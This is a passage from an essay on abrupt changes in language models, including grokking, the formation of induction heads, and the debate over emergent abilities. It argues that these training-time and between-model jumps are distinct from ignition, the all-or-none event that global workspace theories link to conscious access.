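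Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that the extra training in the OLMoE study makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the lag. They avoided that extra training in their own experiment. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested grammar with pairs of sentences, only one of which is acceptable. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

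For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues found the shortest phrase that contains the contrast and the words needed to judge it. For "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", the two forms of this phrase would be "dogs bark" and "dogs barks". They then checked whether either the correct or the incorrect form appeared word for word in the training text. Pairs for which one did were used as the training set, and the rest as the test set.

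In five areas of grammar, models reached 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs before the unexposed ones. Muckatira and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 random divisions of the same sizes to check whether the lag could be an accident of how the pairs were divided. They kept an area only if its lag was significant in at least two of three training runs, so the five areas can't be used to estimate how common the effect is.

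The random divisions don't rule out another explanation. Phrases that occur word for word in the training text are probably more common and may be easier for that reason. The result also shows only a delay between two rising curves, whereas the arithmetic networks showed both a delay and a sudden jump. For language models, the evidence for delayed generalisation is therefore better than the evidence for a sudden jump.

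A change in much smaller models looks more abrupt. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* follows a 3.6-million-parameter model as it learns to write Shakespeare one character at a time. In five runs, the average length of the real words in its output rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters around epochs 230–250. The variety of misspelled fragments peaked around the same time and then collapsed. The count of the word "you" rose as the counts of "y" and "yo" fell.

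The training loss changed smoothly at that point, while a measure of the output changed abruptly. In the addition network, by contrast, the loss changed abruptly while internal measures changed smoothly. A word is correct only if several characters in a row are correct, so steady improvement on single characters could make words improve late and suddenly. One small model and one short body of text are not enough to establish how general the change is.

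### How two attention heads continue a pattern

Larger language models go through a better-documented change early in training, when induction heads form. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. It computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the higher that position's score. The head turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to mix information from those positions.

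Suppose a text has mentioned "Captain Okafor" and later reaches the word "Captain" again. For simplicity, let each word be one token. Two heads in different layers can work together to predict "Okafor":

1. When the text first mentions the name, a previous-token head in an earlier layer copies information about "Captain" into the position of "Okafor". That position now carries a record of the word before it.
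2. At the second "Captain", an induction head in a later layer forms a query from the current word.
3. The query matches the key at "Okafor", because this key reflects the record that "Captain" came before.
4. The induction head puts most of its attention on "Okafor" and copies it forward, which raises its score as the next word.

The same steps continue any sequence "A B ... A" with "B", including sequences the model never saw in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines induction heads by their behavior on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and must make that following token more likely as the next prediction. Ordinary transformers with only one layer cannot form such heads because they have no earlier layer to leave the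 record.

### A narrow window early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, using checkpoints saved during a single training run of each. To measure how much earlier text improves a model's predictions, they compared its loss on the 50th token with its loss on the 500th and called the difference the in-context learning score.

In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, in the geometric average. After this rise, the difference stayed roughly constant, and it was similar across models of very different sizes.

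Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve showed a small bump then, the only one in training. Because the loss averages over many thousands of tokens, a visible bump suggests a widespread change in behaviour.

Some predictions became worse after the change. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter". Models gave "Potter" a lower probability there than they had before the change, as one would expect of a mechanism that repeats what followed the same word earlier.

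The control parameter is again the amount of training, here counted in tokens. The order parameter can be the in-context learning score or a score for how strongly a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The pair of heads persists in the weights and can be used on any later text.

It is a little uncertain how abrupt the change is in the larger models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for each. The window covers perhaps only 1–2% of a large model's training, but it still contains billions of tokens.

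The onset may be sudden partly because the mechanism needs two heads. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes previous-token heads as developing first and induction heads following. An induction head has nothing to match without the record that a previous-token head leaves, so training does little to strengthen it before then.

A rough model makes the effect visible. Let $u$ and $v$ be the strengths of the two heads and suppose that the benefit depends on their product, $p = uv$. If training lowers the loss $\tfrac12(1-p)^2$ and the two strengths are equal, then

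$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(1-p).$$

If both strengths start at 0.01, $p$ takes 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1 and only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Progress speeds up because each head makes improvements in the other more useful. The heads amplify each other through changes in the weights from one training step to the next.

### Testing what the heads contribute

Two changes in the same window might share a cause without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that models learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would help both induction heads and other mechanisms.

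To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of two. In this version, each head mixes the key of every position with the key of the position before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head. A head now has access to the previous token without help from an earlier layer. As predicted, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning that they otherwise lacked, and models with more layers acquired it earlier. The result shows that an easy way to match on the previous token is enough to bring about the improvement. It doesn't show that large models rely on nothing else.

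In their other test, Olsson and colleagues left training unchanged and switched off individual heads in trained models while the models processed text. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Results from small models with MLPs also suggested this, but were harder to interpret because the two kinds of layer interact. They did not run the test on their full-scale models. Switching off a head shows what it contributes to an episode at a given checkpoint, whereas changing the architecture shows what affects when the head forms.

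Later work has considerably narrowed the role of induction heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) point out that researchers use "in-context learning" to mean two things. One is the falling loss that Olsson and colleagues measured. The other is few-shot learning, in which the model does a task after seeing some examples of it in the prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that the examples in a prompt have in common. Adding this output to a model's activations can make the model carry out the task without useful examples. In 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, they replaced the output of selected heads with its average and measured few-shot accuracy. Because some heads score highly as both types, they also ran the comparison with those heads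 excluded. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

For the falling loss, the pattern was reversed in all but the smaller models, although the difference shrank as the models got larger. The original finding still holds for the measure Olsson and colleagues used, but the broader claim that induction heads account for most learning from examples looks doubtful in larger models. The two kinds of head may not be entirely separate. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which handle abstract patterns and whose outputs resemble function vectors.

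In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared abruptly at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads formed and then kept rising slowly.

Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could matter greatly for how few-shot learning develops, even though a finished model can do without them. Testing this would require removing them during training. The conversions also show that a head formed in the abrupt change can take on a different function with further training.

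### The finished head at work

Once training has produced an induction head, its behaviour in an episode follows from a simple formula. Suppose that one earlier token among 100 matches and that its score exceeds the equal scores of the other 99 by $\Delta$. The head's attention to the match is

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+99}.$$

An advantage of 3 gives the match 0.17 of the attention, an advantage of 5 gives it 0.60, and 7 gives it 0.92. Within this episode, $\Delta$ is the control parameter and attention to the match is the order parameter. The curve is steep, but attention can also take any value in between, such as 0.36 at $\Delta = 4$.

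The formula is equivalent to $a = \sigma(\Delta - \ln 99)$, which has the form of the single workspace unit without its feedback term. With feedback, raising the unit's input from 2.0 to 2.1 moved its activity from 0.10 to 0.99, whereas raising $\Delta$ from 4.5 to 4.6, even near the steepest part of the attention curve, moves attention only from 0.48 to 0.50. A given set of scores always yields one set of attention weights, so the head cannot have two possible states under the same input. Its output passes on to later layers, so it cannot return to raise the scores that produced it.

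Partial attention is common in practice. Olsson and colleagues examined an induction head in a 40-layer model that also matched abstract patterns, such as a month followed by an animal. On a range of such problems, it put an average of about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. That average alone doesn't rule out a mixture of complete successes and complete failures, and the same is true of an average brain response. But the formula shows that, at least for a single head, attention varies continuously with the scores.

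Training and text can both change $\Delta$. If training increased $\Delta$ from 3 to 7, attention to the same matching token would rise from 0.17 to 0.92 across successive checkpoints. With the weights fixed, a series of better and better matches in the text could produce the same rise without any change in what the model had learned.

Nothing in the head holds its attention in place afterwards. At the next token, the head forms a new query and computes new scores, and if nothing matches, the earlier pattern of attention is gone. A copied word can still have a lasting effect through the text, once the software has added it there. After "Captain Okafor", the head may find an earlier "Okafor" and copy the word that followed it, and so on through a whole repeated passage.

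## Emergent abilities: abrupt differences between models of different size

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen in one network during training. Researchers have also reported abrupt differences between finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rises well above it, so researchers could not have predicted the rise by extrapolating from smaller models.

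One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero. The version with 13 billion parameters, which took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations to train, scored clearly higher. Google's LaMDA family showed the same jump at 68 billion parameters.

Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one worked example in the prompt, even the largest GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters and $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ training operations, without the architectural changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

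Wei and colleagues don't treat the model size at which an ability appears as fixed, because a smaller model trained on better data might acquire the same ability.

### Separate models on one graph

Each point on a graph of this kind is a separately trained model. Two checkpoints from one grokking run are the same model at different stages of training, but the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 isn't a later stage of the 13-billion-parameter one, so the jump between them isn't a change that either model went through. The larger model learned to add at some point in its own training, but a graph of finished models doesn't show whether it did so suddenly or gradually.

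The models compared are also far apart in size. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites results for three-digit addition in which accuracy was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last model is more than 13 times as large as the one before it, so the graph would look the same whether accuracy rose steadily or suddenly between those sizes.

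### How a score can create a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$. For an answer of ten tokens:

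| Accuracy per token | Accuracy on whole answers | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

A researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost none at a per-token accuracy of 0.5, a few at 0.8 and what looks like a breakthrough at 0.95, even though the number of wrong tokens falls throughout this range.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss usually falls smoothly as it gets larger. They assume, for illustration, that the loss per token is a power of the number of parameters $N$. With a positive exponent $a$ and a constant $c$, this gives

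$$\ell(N) = \left(\frac{c}{N}\right)^{a}, \qquad p = e^{-\ell(N)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx e^{-L\,\ell(N)}.$$

If $a$ were 0.5, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 would take a model about 10 times as large, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 would take one about 19 times as large again. The "breakthrough" would then span a wide range of sizes, but it could easily look abrupt on a logarithmic axis with few models in that range.

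Small tests make the early part of the curve look flatter than it is. A model with an accuracy of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance.

Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even though each answer is a single letter. The usual scoring gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. If the right option goes from slightly less likely than the most likely wrong option to slightly more likely on many questions at once, the score jumps even though the probabilities barely change.

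Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation by scoring the same GPT-3 answers in two ways. Whole-answer accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition jumped as model size increased, but the number of tokens that needed correcting fell smoothly. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. They then produced "emergent abilities" in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a sharp enough scoring method.

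Wei and colleagues had already seen part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the right answers improved with size among small models whose accuracy was still near chance. They thought the lack of partial credit couldn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward. The point about multiple-choice scoring largely resolves this objection.

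I think the objection is right about long answers, even though, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, a model's errors on different tokens aren't independent. It means that a jump in a score is poor evidence of an equally abrupt difference inside the models. The jump in whole-answer accuracy is still real, and someone who needs correct sums has good reason to prefer the model at 0.95 to the one at 0.5.

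### Jumps that survive other scores

Berti and colleagues' weaker objection is that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to measure arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. That is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues only need the count to show that the models' outputs improve smoothly, whether or not it is a good measure of skill. Berti and colleagues are more persuasive when they point to tasks on which performance jumps even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English.

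Small models also cannot do some tasks, however their answers are scored. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers, and the minimum number depends on the problem's difficulty. Layers come in whole numbers, so a real threshold in size is unsurprising here. It is less clear how many of the abilities on the published graphs have such a threshold.

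In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used pretraining loss (the average loss per token on the training text) as the control parameter instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested checkpoints on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss.

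On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option or with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only to 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of the four options a probability of one quarter.

A threshold in the loss produces one in size. If training on a fixed amount of text gives a loss of $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $L_\infty$ is the part that no increase in size removes and $N_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants, then a model reaches the threshold loss $\eta$ only if

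$$N \ge N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

A smaller model trained on more text might reach the same loss as a larger one. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on how long developers train the model.

Du and colleagues found more of a bend in the curve than a jump, because performance climbs gradually after the threshold. In physics terms, this looks more like a second-order transition than a first-order one. The 2.2 figure doesn't carry over to other models, since the loss depends on the training text and on how the software splits it into tokens. Loss also isn't always a reliable guide to performance on later tasks. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models predicted text equally well but differed dramatically on those tasks.

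In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when an ability appears during training. They used the Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size comes in ten versions that differ only in their random seed. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had occurred earlier in the text. The probability it gave the correct token stayed very low, then rose steeply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of this rise varied from seed to seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smallest models never learned the task, whereas all ten with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did.

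Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the ability and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so learning where to attend seems to have been the main obstacle.

The probability curve alone would be weaker evidence, because probability is $e^{-\ell}$. If the loss falls steadily from 8 to 0, the probability stays below 2% for the first half of the fall and then appears to rise suddenly. But in artificial tasks where Baherwani and colleagues knew the correct attention pattern, the loss itself fell in sudden steps, and one step they examined closely coincided with two heads learning part of that pattern. These are elementary skills in small models, but I find it hard to attribute the result to the scoring method.

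The two kinds of abruptness may be related. If a skill appears suddenly in training, and larger models acquire it sooner, the larger models will have it at the end of training and some smaller ones won't. A graph of the finished models' performance against their size would show a jump, although the sudden change happened separately within each successful run.

### Chance, and two groups of training runs

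Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that researchers usually train only one model at each size, which hides how much results vary with the random seed. They trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the distribution of results had two peaks. Some runs learned a method that worked on the longer numbers, while others with the same architecture but a different seed mostly failed.

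As the models got larger, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

In a made-up example, the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes, and a researcher trains and plots one model of each size, as in a typical graph. The graph has a 54% chance of showing a single clean jump from failure to success, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, depending on luck. Another researcher might get a success followed by a failure at a larger size.

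The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so the two peaks don't depend on counting only perfect answers. No run succeeded below a minimum capacity. The successful group appeared suddenly when the models reached three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer, though most runs at those sizes still failed.

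Training hundreds of large models would be too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers started from Qwen2.5, a family of already trained language models. They reset the model's last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the copies with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around chance or better. The two groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to give a valid answer, and the copies shared most of their starting weights, so this is weaker evidence about separate full-scale training runs.

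### Peaks across runs and peaks across episodes

These two peaks resemble the two-state responses to vowels in noise, but each entry in Zhao and colleagues' histograms represents a trained model, whereas each entry in the analysis of the vowel recordings represented a single trial, with many trials from the same listener.

A histogram across models can have two peaks when a histogram across each model's episodes has only one, and the reverse is also possible. If 40 of 80 models solve every problem and the other 40 solve none, there are two peaks across models, but each model does the same thing in every episode. If instead each of the 80 models responds fully to a borderline input in half of its episodes and not at all in the rest, every model averages about 50%. The histogram across models then has a single peak and doesn't show the two states within each model.

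Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to separating the two. They trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the models on new sentences, where following the correct rule would score 100% and following the simpler one would score 0%. Across runs, the scores of three-layer models formed a single group at around 70%, which means that each model applied the rules inconsistently. The scores of six-layer models formed two groups, most at 100% and some at 0%, so each model applied one rule consistently. The three-layer models' mixed results came from different sentences, so they don't show that a model could apply either rule to the same sentence.

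Chance also acts at a different time in the two phenomena. The seed and the training determine which group a model belongs to before anyone uses it, and a clearer question won't give it a rule it never learned. In ignition, chance acts on each trial, so a listener can miss a vowel on one trial and hear the same vowel on the next.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now disagree mostly about how many jumps are real and how predictable they are. Berti and colleagues conclude that smoother scores remove some jumps but not others. They cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. Model size had a similar threshold, and both thresholds showed up in the loss.

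Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with model size. This is evidence against a universal size threshold for any of the skills tested. Particular model families could still change suddenly, because if each family jumps at a different size, the pooled results would show a gradual increase.

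A small model may also be capable of more than its score suggests. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which extra training on a task brought out abilities that smaller models had seemed to lack, and takes this as a reason to suspect that some emergence reflects the method of evaluation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the leaps in ability are. Its example is a sharp improvement in adding large numbers when users prompted models to work step by step. Changing the prompt does not change the weights, so "emergent" now covers differences between episodes as well as between models.

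Some authors think the curves are the wrong thing to debate. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a network has formed a new internal organisation that allows a simpler description of how it works. The shape of the curve, whether abrupt or gradual, doesn't settle whether this has happened. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also considers the debate over scores a distraction, but argues that the abilities are emergent because they arise from the interaction of many simple units. By Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard, most claims of emergence are still open. Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue and note that researchers have checked only a handful for an internal mechanism.

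### Consciousness at a certain size

The dispute affects how plausible it is that consciousness might appear suddenly once models reach some size, as other abilities seem to have done. If scoring produced all the jumps, emergent abilities would give no reason to expect a sudden onset, though large models might still be conscious. The scoring of a consciousness test could also produce a jump. If a model had to meet ten criteria to count as conscious, and its chance of meeting each rose steadily with size, its chance of meeting all ten would follow the same curve as the ten-token answers.

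I think the evidence on attention patterns and minimum depth suggests that some jumps are real. If so, models of different sizes can differ abruptly in their mechanisms, which would make a sudden onset of consciousness more credible in principle. It wouldn't show that any of these mechanisms is related to consciousness, and a jump in arithmetic or exam scores is hardly evidence of that. To show it, someone would have to specify which mechanism matters and then look for it in the models.

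Whether an ability emerges might also depend on how far the pretraining loss has fallen rather than on model size, in which case a small model trained for longer could cross the same threshold as a large one. If the outcome also depends on the random seed, two models with the same size, architecture and training data could differ in whether they have the relevant mechanism, so researchers would need to examine each trained model individually.

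## Why a sharp change in training is not ignition

Grokking, the formation of induction heads and the jumps between model sizes all concern the weights a network ends up with. Ignition concerns what happens to one input when the weights are already in place. The argument for keeping them apart has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ignition is a change in a system's activations during one episode, while its weights stay the same.
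2. A training-time transition is a change in the weights. It shows up as a difference between the episodes of an earlier checkpoint and those of a later one.
3. A jump between model sizes is a difference between separately trained systems, each with its own weights.
4. So neither a training-time transition nor a jump between model sizes is an ignition event.

This follows almost directly from the definitions, which limits what it can establish. Someone could accept it and still think that a model that learned abruptly has probably acquired ignition too. Rejecting that inference requires a separate claim about evidence, that a sharp change during training or across model sizes doesn't show that a model has the capacity for ignition.

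Abrupt learning could still turn out to be a decent sign of ignition, even though it is a different event. This would be the case if models that learned a skill abruptly usually went on to process inputs with a threshold, and models that learned it smoothly usually didn't. To establish such a link, researchers would have to measure both kinds of abruptness in many models. The networks they understand best give no reason to expect one. The addition network grokked, but it computes each answer in a single forward pass, has no loop in which activity could amplify itself, and always produces the same activations for the same pair of numbers.

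### Separate explanations for separate changes

Researchers can sometimes predict a training-time transition before training starts, without considering any input to the trained model. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads form. The formula uses the context size (how much text the model reads at once), the batch size (how many texts contribute to each update of the weights) and a constant found by experiment. Nobody could predict from such settings alone whether a flashed digit will ignite a workspace, because that also depends on the digit, the mask and the viewer's attention.

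In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) study both kinds of change in the same networks. They trained transformers on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A trained network adapts to whichever chain produced its input sequence, without changing its weights. The networks differ in whether they recall memorised chains or generalise to new ones, and in whether they rely on how often each symbol occurs or how often one symbol follows another.

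Among the networks that generalise, the switch from single-symbol to pair statistics is sharp. Gibson and colleagues explain this switch with a theory of how training changes the weights. They explain the finished network's adaptation to a particular sequence in terms of its circuits, and neither explanation could replace the other.

Dehaene and Naccache make a similar distinction in their commentary on Claude, Anthropic's language model. They credit training with producing the J-space, a set of internal representations that the model is poised to put into words and that resembles a global workspace. The initial architecture did not set this space apart, and nothing in the training explicitly promoted it. Yet they write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated", because Anthropic's study had not established that contents enter the space in an all-or-none way. Additional analyses partly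 supported ignition by showing that ambiguous evidence gave way to a single interpretation in the later layers. These analyses examined how a trained model processes particular inputs, which was necessary because ignition happens during a single run.

### Content, duration, repeatability and reversibility

| | Ignition | Training-time transition | Jump between model sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One item, such as the digit 7, becomes available for report and reasoning | A skill or mechanism that applies to many inputs | A skill that one model has and another lacks |
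| Duration | Starts a few hundred milliseconds after the stimulus and lasts until the activity gives way | Takes up to many thousands of training steps, and the result stays in the weights | None, because no single system changes |
| Repeatability | Can happen many times in one system, and may fail on one trial and occur on the next | Normally happens once per run, so repeating it takes a new run | Repeating the comparison means training new models, and the random seed may alter the result |
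| Reversibility | Ends without any change to the weights | Takes further training to undo | There is nothing to reverse |

Both changes make information usable, so it is easy to overlook that ignition requires a specific content for the workspace to broadcast. When induction heads form, a model gets better at continuing repeated passages of any kind, but no particular name or word becomes available to it at that moment.

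Repeatability matters most in the laboratory, where one listener can complete enough trials for researchers to check whether the responses fall into two groups. A training run forms its induction heads only once, so it doesn't allow the same check.

The contrast in reversibility needs some qualification. A researcher can undo a training-time transition in seconds by loading an earlier checkpoint, but this only replaces the later weights with earlier ones, and the later weights stay on the disk. An ignited state can also leave a trace in a brain, because brains learn from what they perceive. That trace is a further change, made to the brain's connections, and it can remain after the perception has ended.

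### Turning up the feedback

The one-unit model of a workspace had a feedback weight $w$ of 8. Training would change $w$, so varying it shows how learning and access could be related. The unit still settles where $r = \sigma(wr + s - 5)$, with $r$ its activity and $s$ the input. Differentiating this condition gives the steepness of the unit's response to a small increase in input:

$$\frac{dr}{ds} = \frac{r(1-r)}{1 - w\,r(1-r)}.$$

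The product $r(1-r)$ has its maximum, $\tfrac14$, at $r = \tfrac12$. For any $w$ below 4, the steepest slope is therefore $1/(4-w)$, and at $w = 4$ it becomes infinite. Only when $w$ is above 4, as at $w = 8$, is there a range of activity in which the unit can't settle, and the unit is then bistable for some inputs.

| Feedback weight $w$ | Steepest slope | Activity as the input slowly rises |
|---|---|---|
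| 1 | 0.33 | Rises smoothly |
| 3 | 1.0 | Rises smoothly |
| 3.9 | 10 | Rises smoothly but very steeply |
| 4.1 | No limit | Jumps from 0.42 to 0.65 |
| 5 | No limit | Jumps from 0.28 to 0.89 |
| 8 | No limit | Jumps from 0.15 to 0.99 |

The speed of learning does not determine whether access is smooth or abrupt. Suppose that a few training steps raise $w$ from 1 to 3. This looks like a sudden change on a graph of $w$ against training steps, but it only triples the maximum slope, from 0.33 to 1.0. The unit still has one stable state for every input, and its activity passes through every level as it rises. Now suppose that $w$ rises from 3.9 to 4.1 over ten thousand steps. The graph shows no sudden change, but the unit now has a threshold at which its activity jumps.

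The second change has a sharp boundary in the equation, at $w = 4$, but an experimenter would see it clearly only when $w$ was some way past 4. At $w = 4.1$ the unit is bistable only for inputs between about 2.945 and 2.955. With a little noise, it would look much like the unit at $w = 3.9$, where activity already climbs very steeply with input.

The features of ignition would also arrive at different times. Activity can outlast the input only if the bistable range extends down to an input of zero, which in this model requires $w$ to reach about 7.92. A unit whose feedback grew steadily from 3 to 8 during training would gain a threshold at 4, but its activity would still fall back as soon as the input stopped until near the end of training.

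### Training builds the capacity

One could reply that training produces a unit's capacity for ignition. If training raises the unit's $w$ from 3 to 8, the step at which $w$ passes 4 looks like the moment when ignition originated.

The sharp change in training gave the unit the capacity to ignite. After that step, a suitable input would make its activity jump, but if no such input ever arrived, the unit would never ignite. Ignition is a later event, and the same unit can ignite many times.

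Infants provide a natural example, since growth and experience change their brains over months while each perception takes about a second. In *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, Kouider and colleagues (2013) recorded brain responses to faces in infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months. The faces at first flashed by too fast for even an adult to notice, then stayed on screen for longer and longer, according to Science News' *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies’ brains*.

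In all three age groups, a late slow wave responded nonlinearly around the duration where the researchers expected the threshold for perception. In the 5-month-olds, the wave was weak and started about 900 milliseconds after the face appeared. In the older infants, it started at around 750 milliseconds and was more sustained. Development between 5 and 15 months changed the response that a face could evoke, but each response was still a separate event tied to one face, distinct from the development that made it possible.

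The change with age also seems to have been gradual. Kouider and colleagues describe a slow acceleration of mechanisms already present in infancy, and the onset came only about 150 milliseconds earlier in the older groups than in the youngest. Slow growth in $w$ would look roughly like this in a unit that already has a threshold. The parallel is loose, though, because a nonlinear average doesn't establish that single responses fall into two groups.

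It is uncertain whether the wave marks conscious perception, because infants can't say what they saw. *Neural dynamics of prediction and surprise in infants* notes that other work has linked it to recognition memory. But *Infant Consciousness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes attentional blink studies in which infants of three to five months showed a delayed but comparable version of the adult signature. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026), most respondents at two conferences on consciousness favoured the view that newborns are conscious. More of them placed the neural basis of infant consciousness in sensory cortex than anywhere else, which doesn't fit well with treating a late, widespread response as the marker. The distinction between development and response doesn't depend on settling this question, because it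 requires only a brain response that changes with age and still occurs separately for each stimulus.

Learning in adult animals can also selectively change the later part of a response. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, recorded from visual area V4 in macaques learning to detect a line of aligned elements in a cluttered background. The early response, driven directly by signals from the eyes, stayed stable. Only the late response, which reflects feedback from higher areas, grew stronger. The animals improved only at the orientation they had practised, but late activity increased in neurons of every tuning. Guo and colleagues suggest that learning strengthens higher-level representations, which then send diffuse feedback to lower areas.

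That is close to what raising $w$ does in the one-unit model, and it supports the idea that training can create or strengthen the feedback that ignition requires. But to find this, Guo and colleagues had to separate the early and late parts of responses to individual displays, and a curve of the animals' improvement doesn't show those parts.

### The same mathematics

A more technical objection is that ignition and abrupt learning are both bifurcations, qualitative changes in a system's behaviour as a parameter varies. In the one-unit equation, $s$ and $w$ are both parameters. If we plot $s$ against $w$, the combinations that give two stable states form a wedge with its tip at $w = 4$ and $s = 3$. A change in either parameter can take the system across an edge of the wedge, and activity can jump in either case. Nothing in bifurcation theory identifies one crossing as perception and the other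 as learning.

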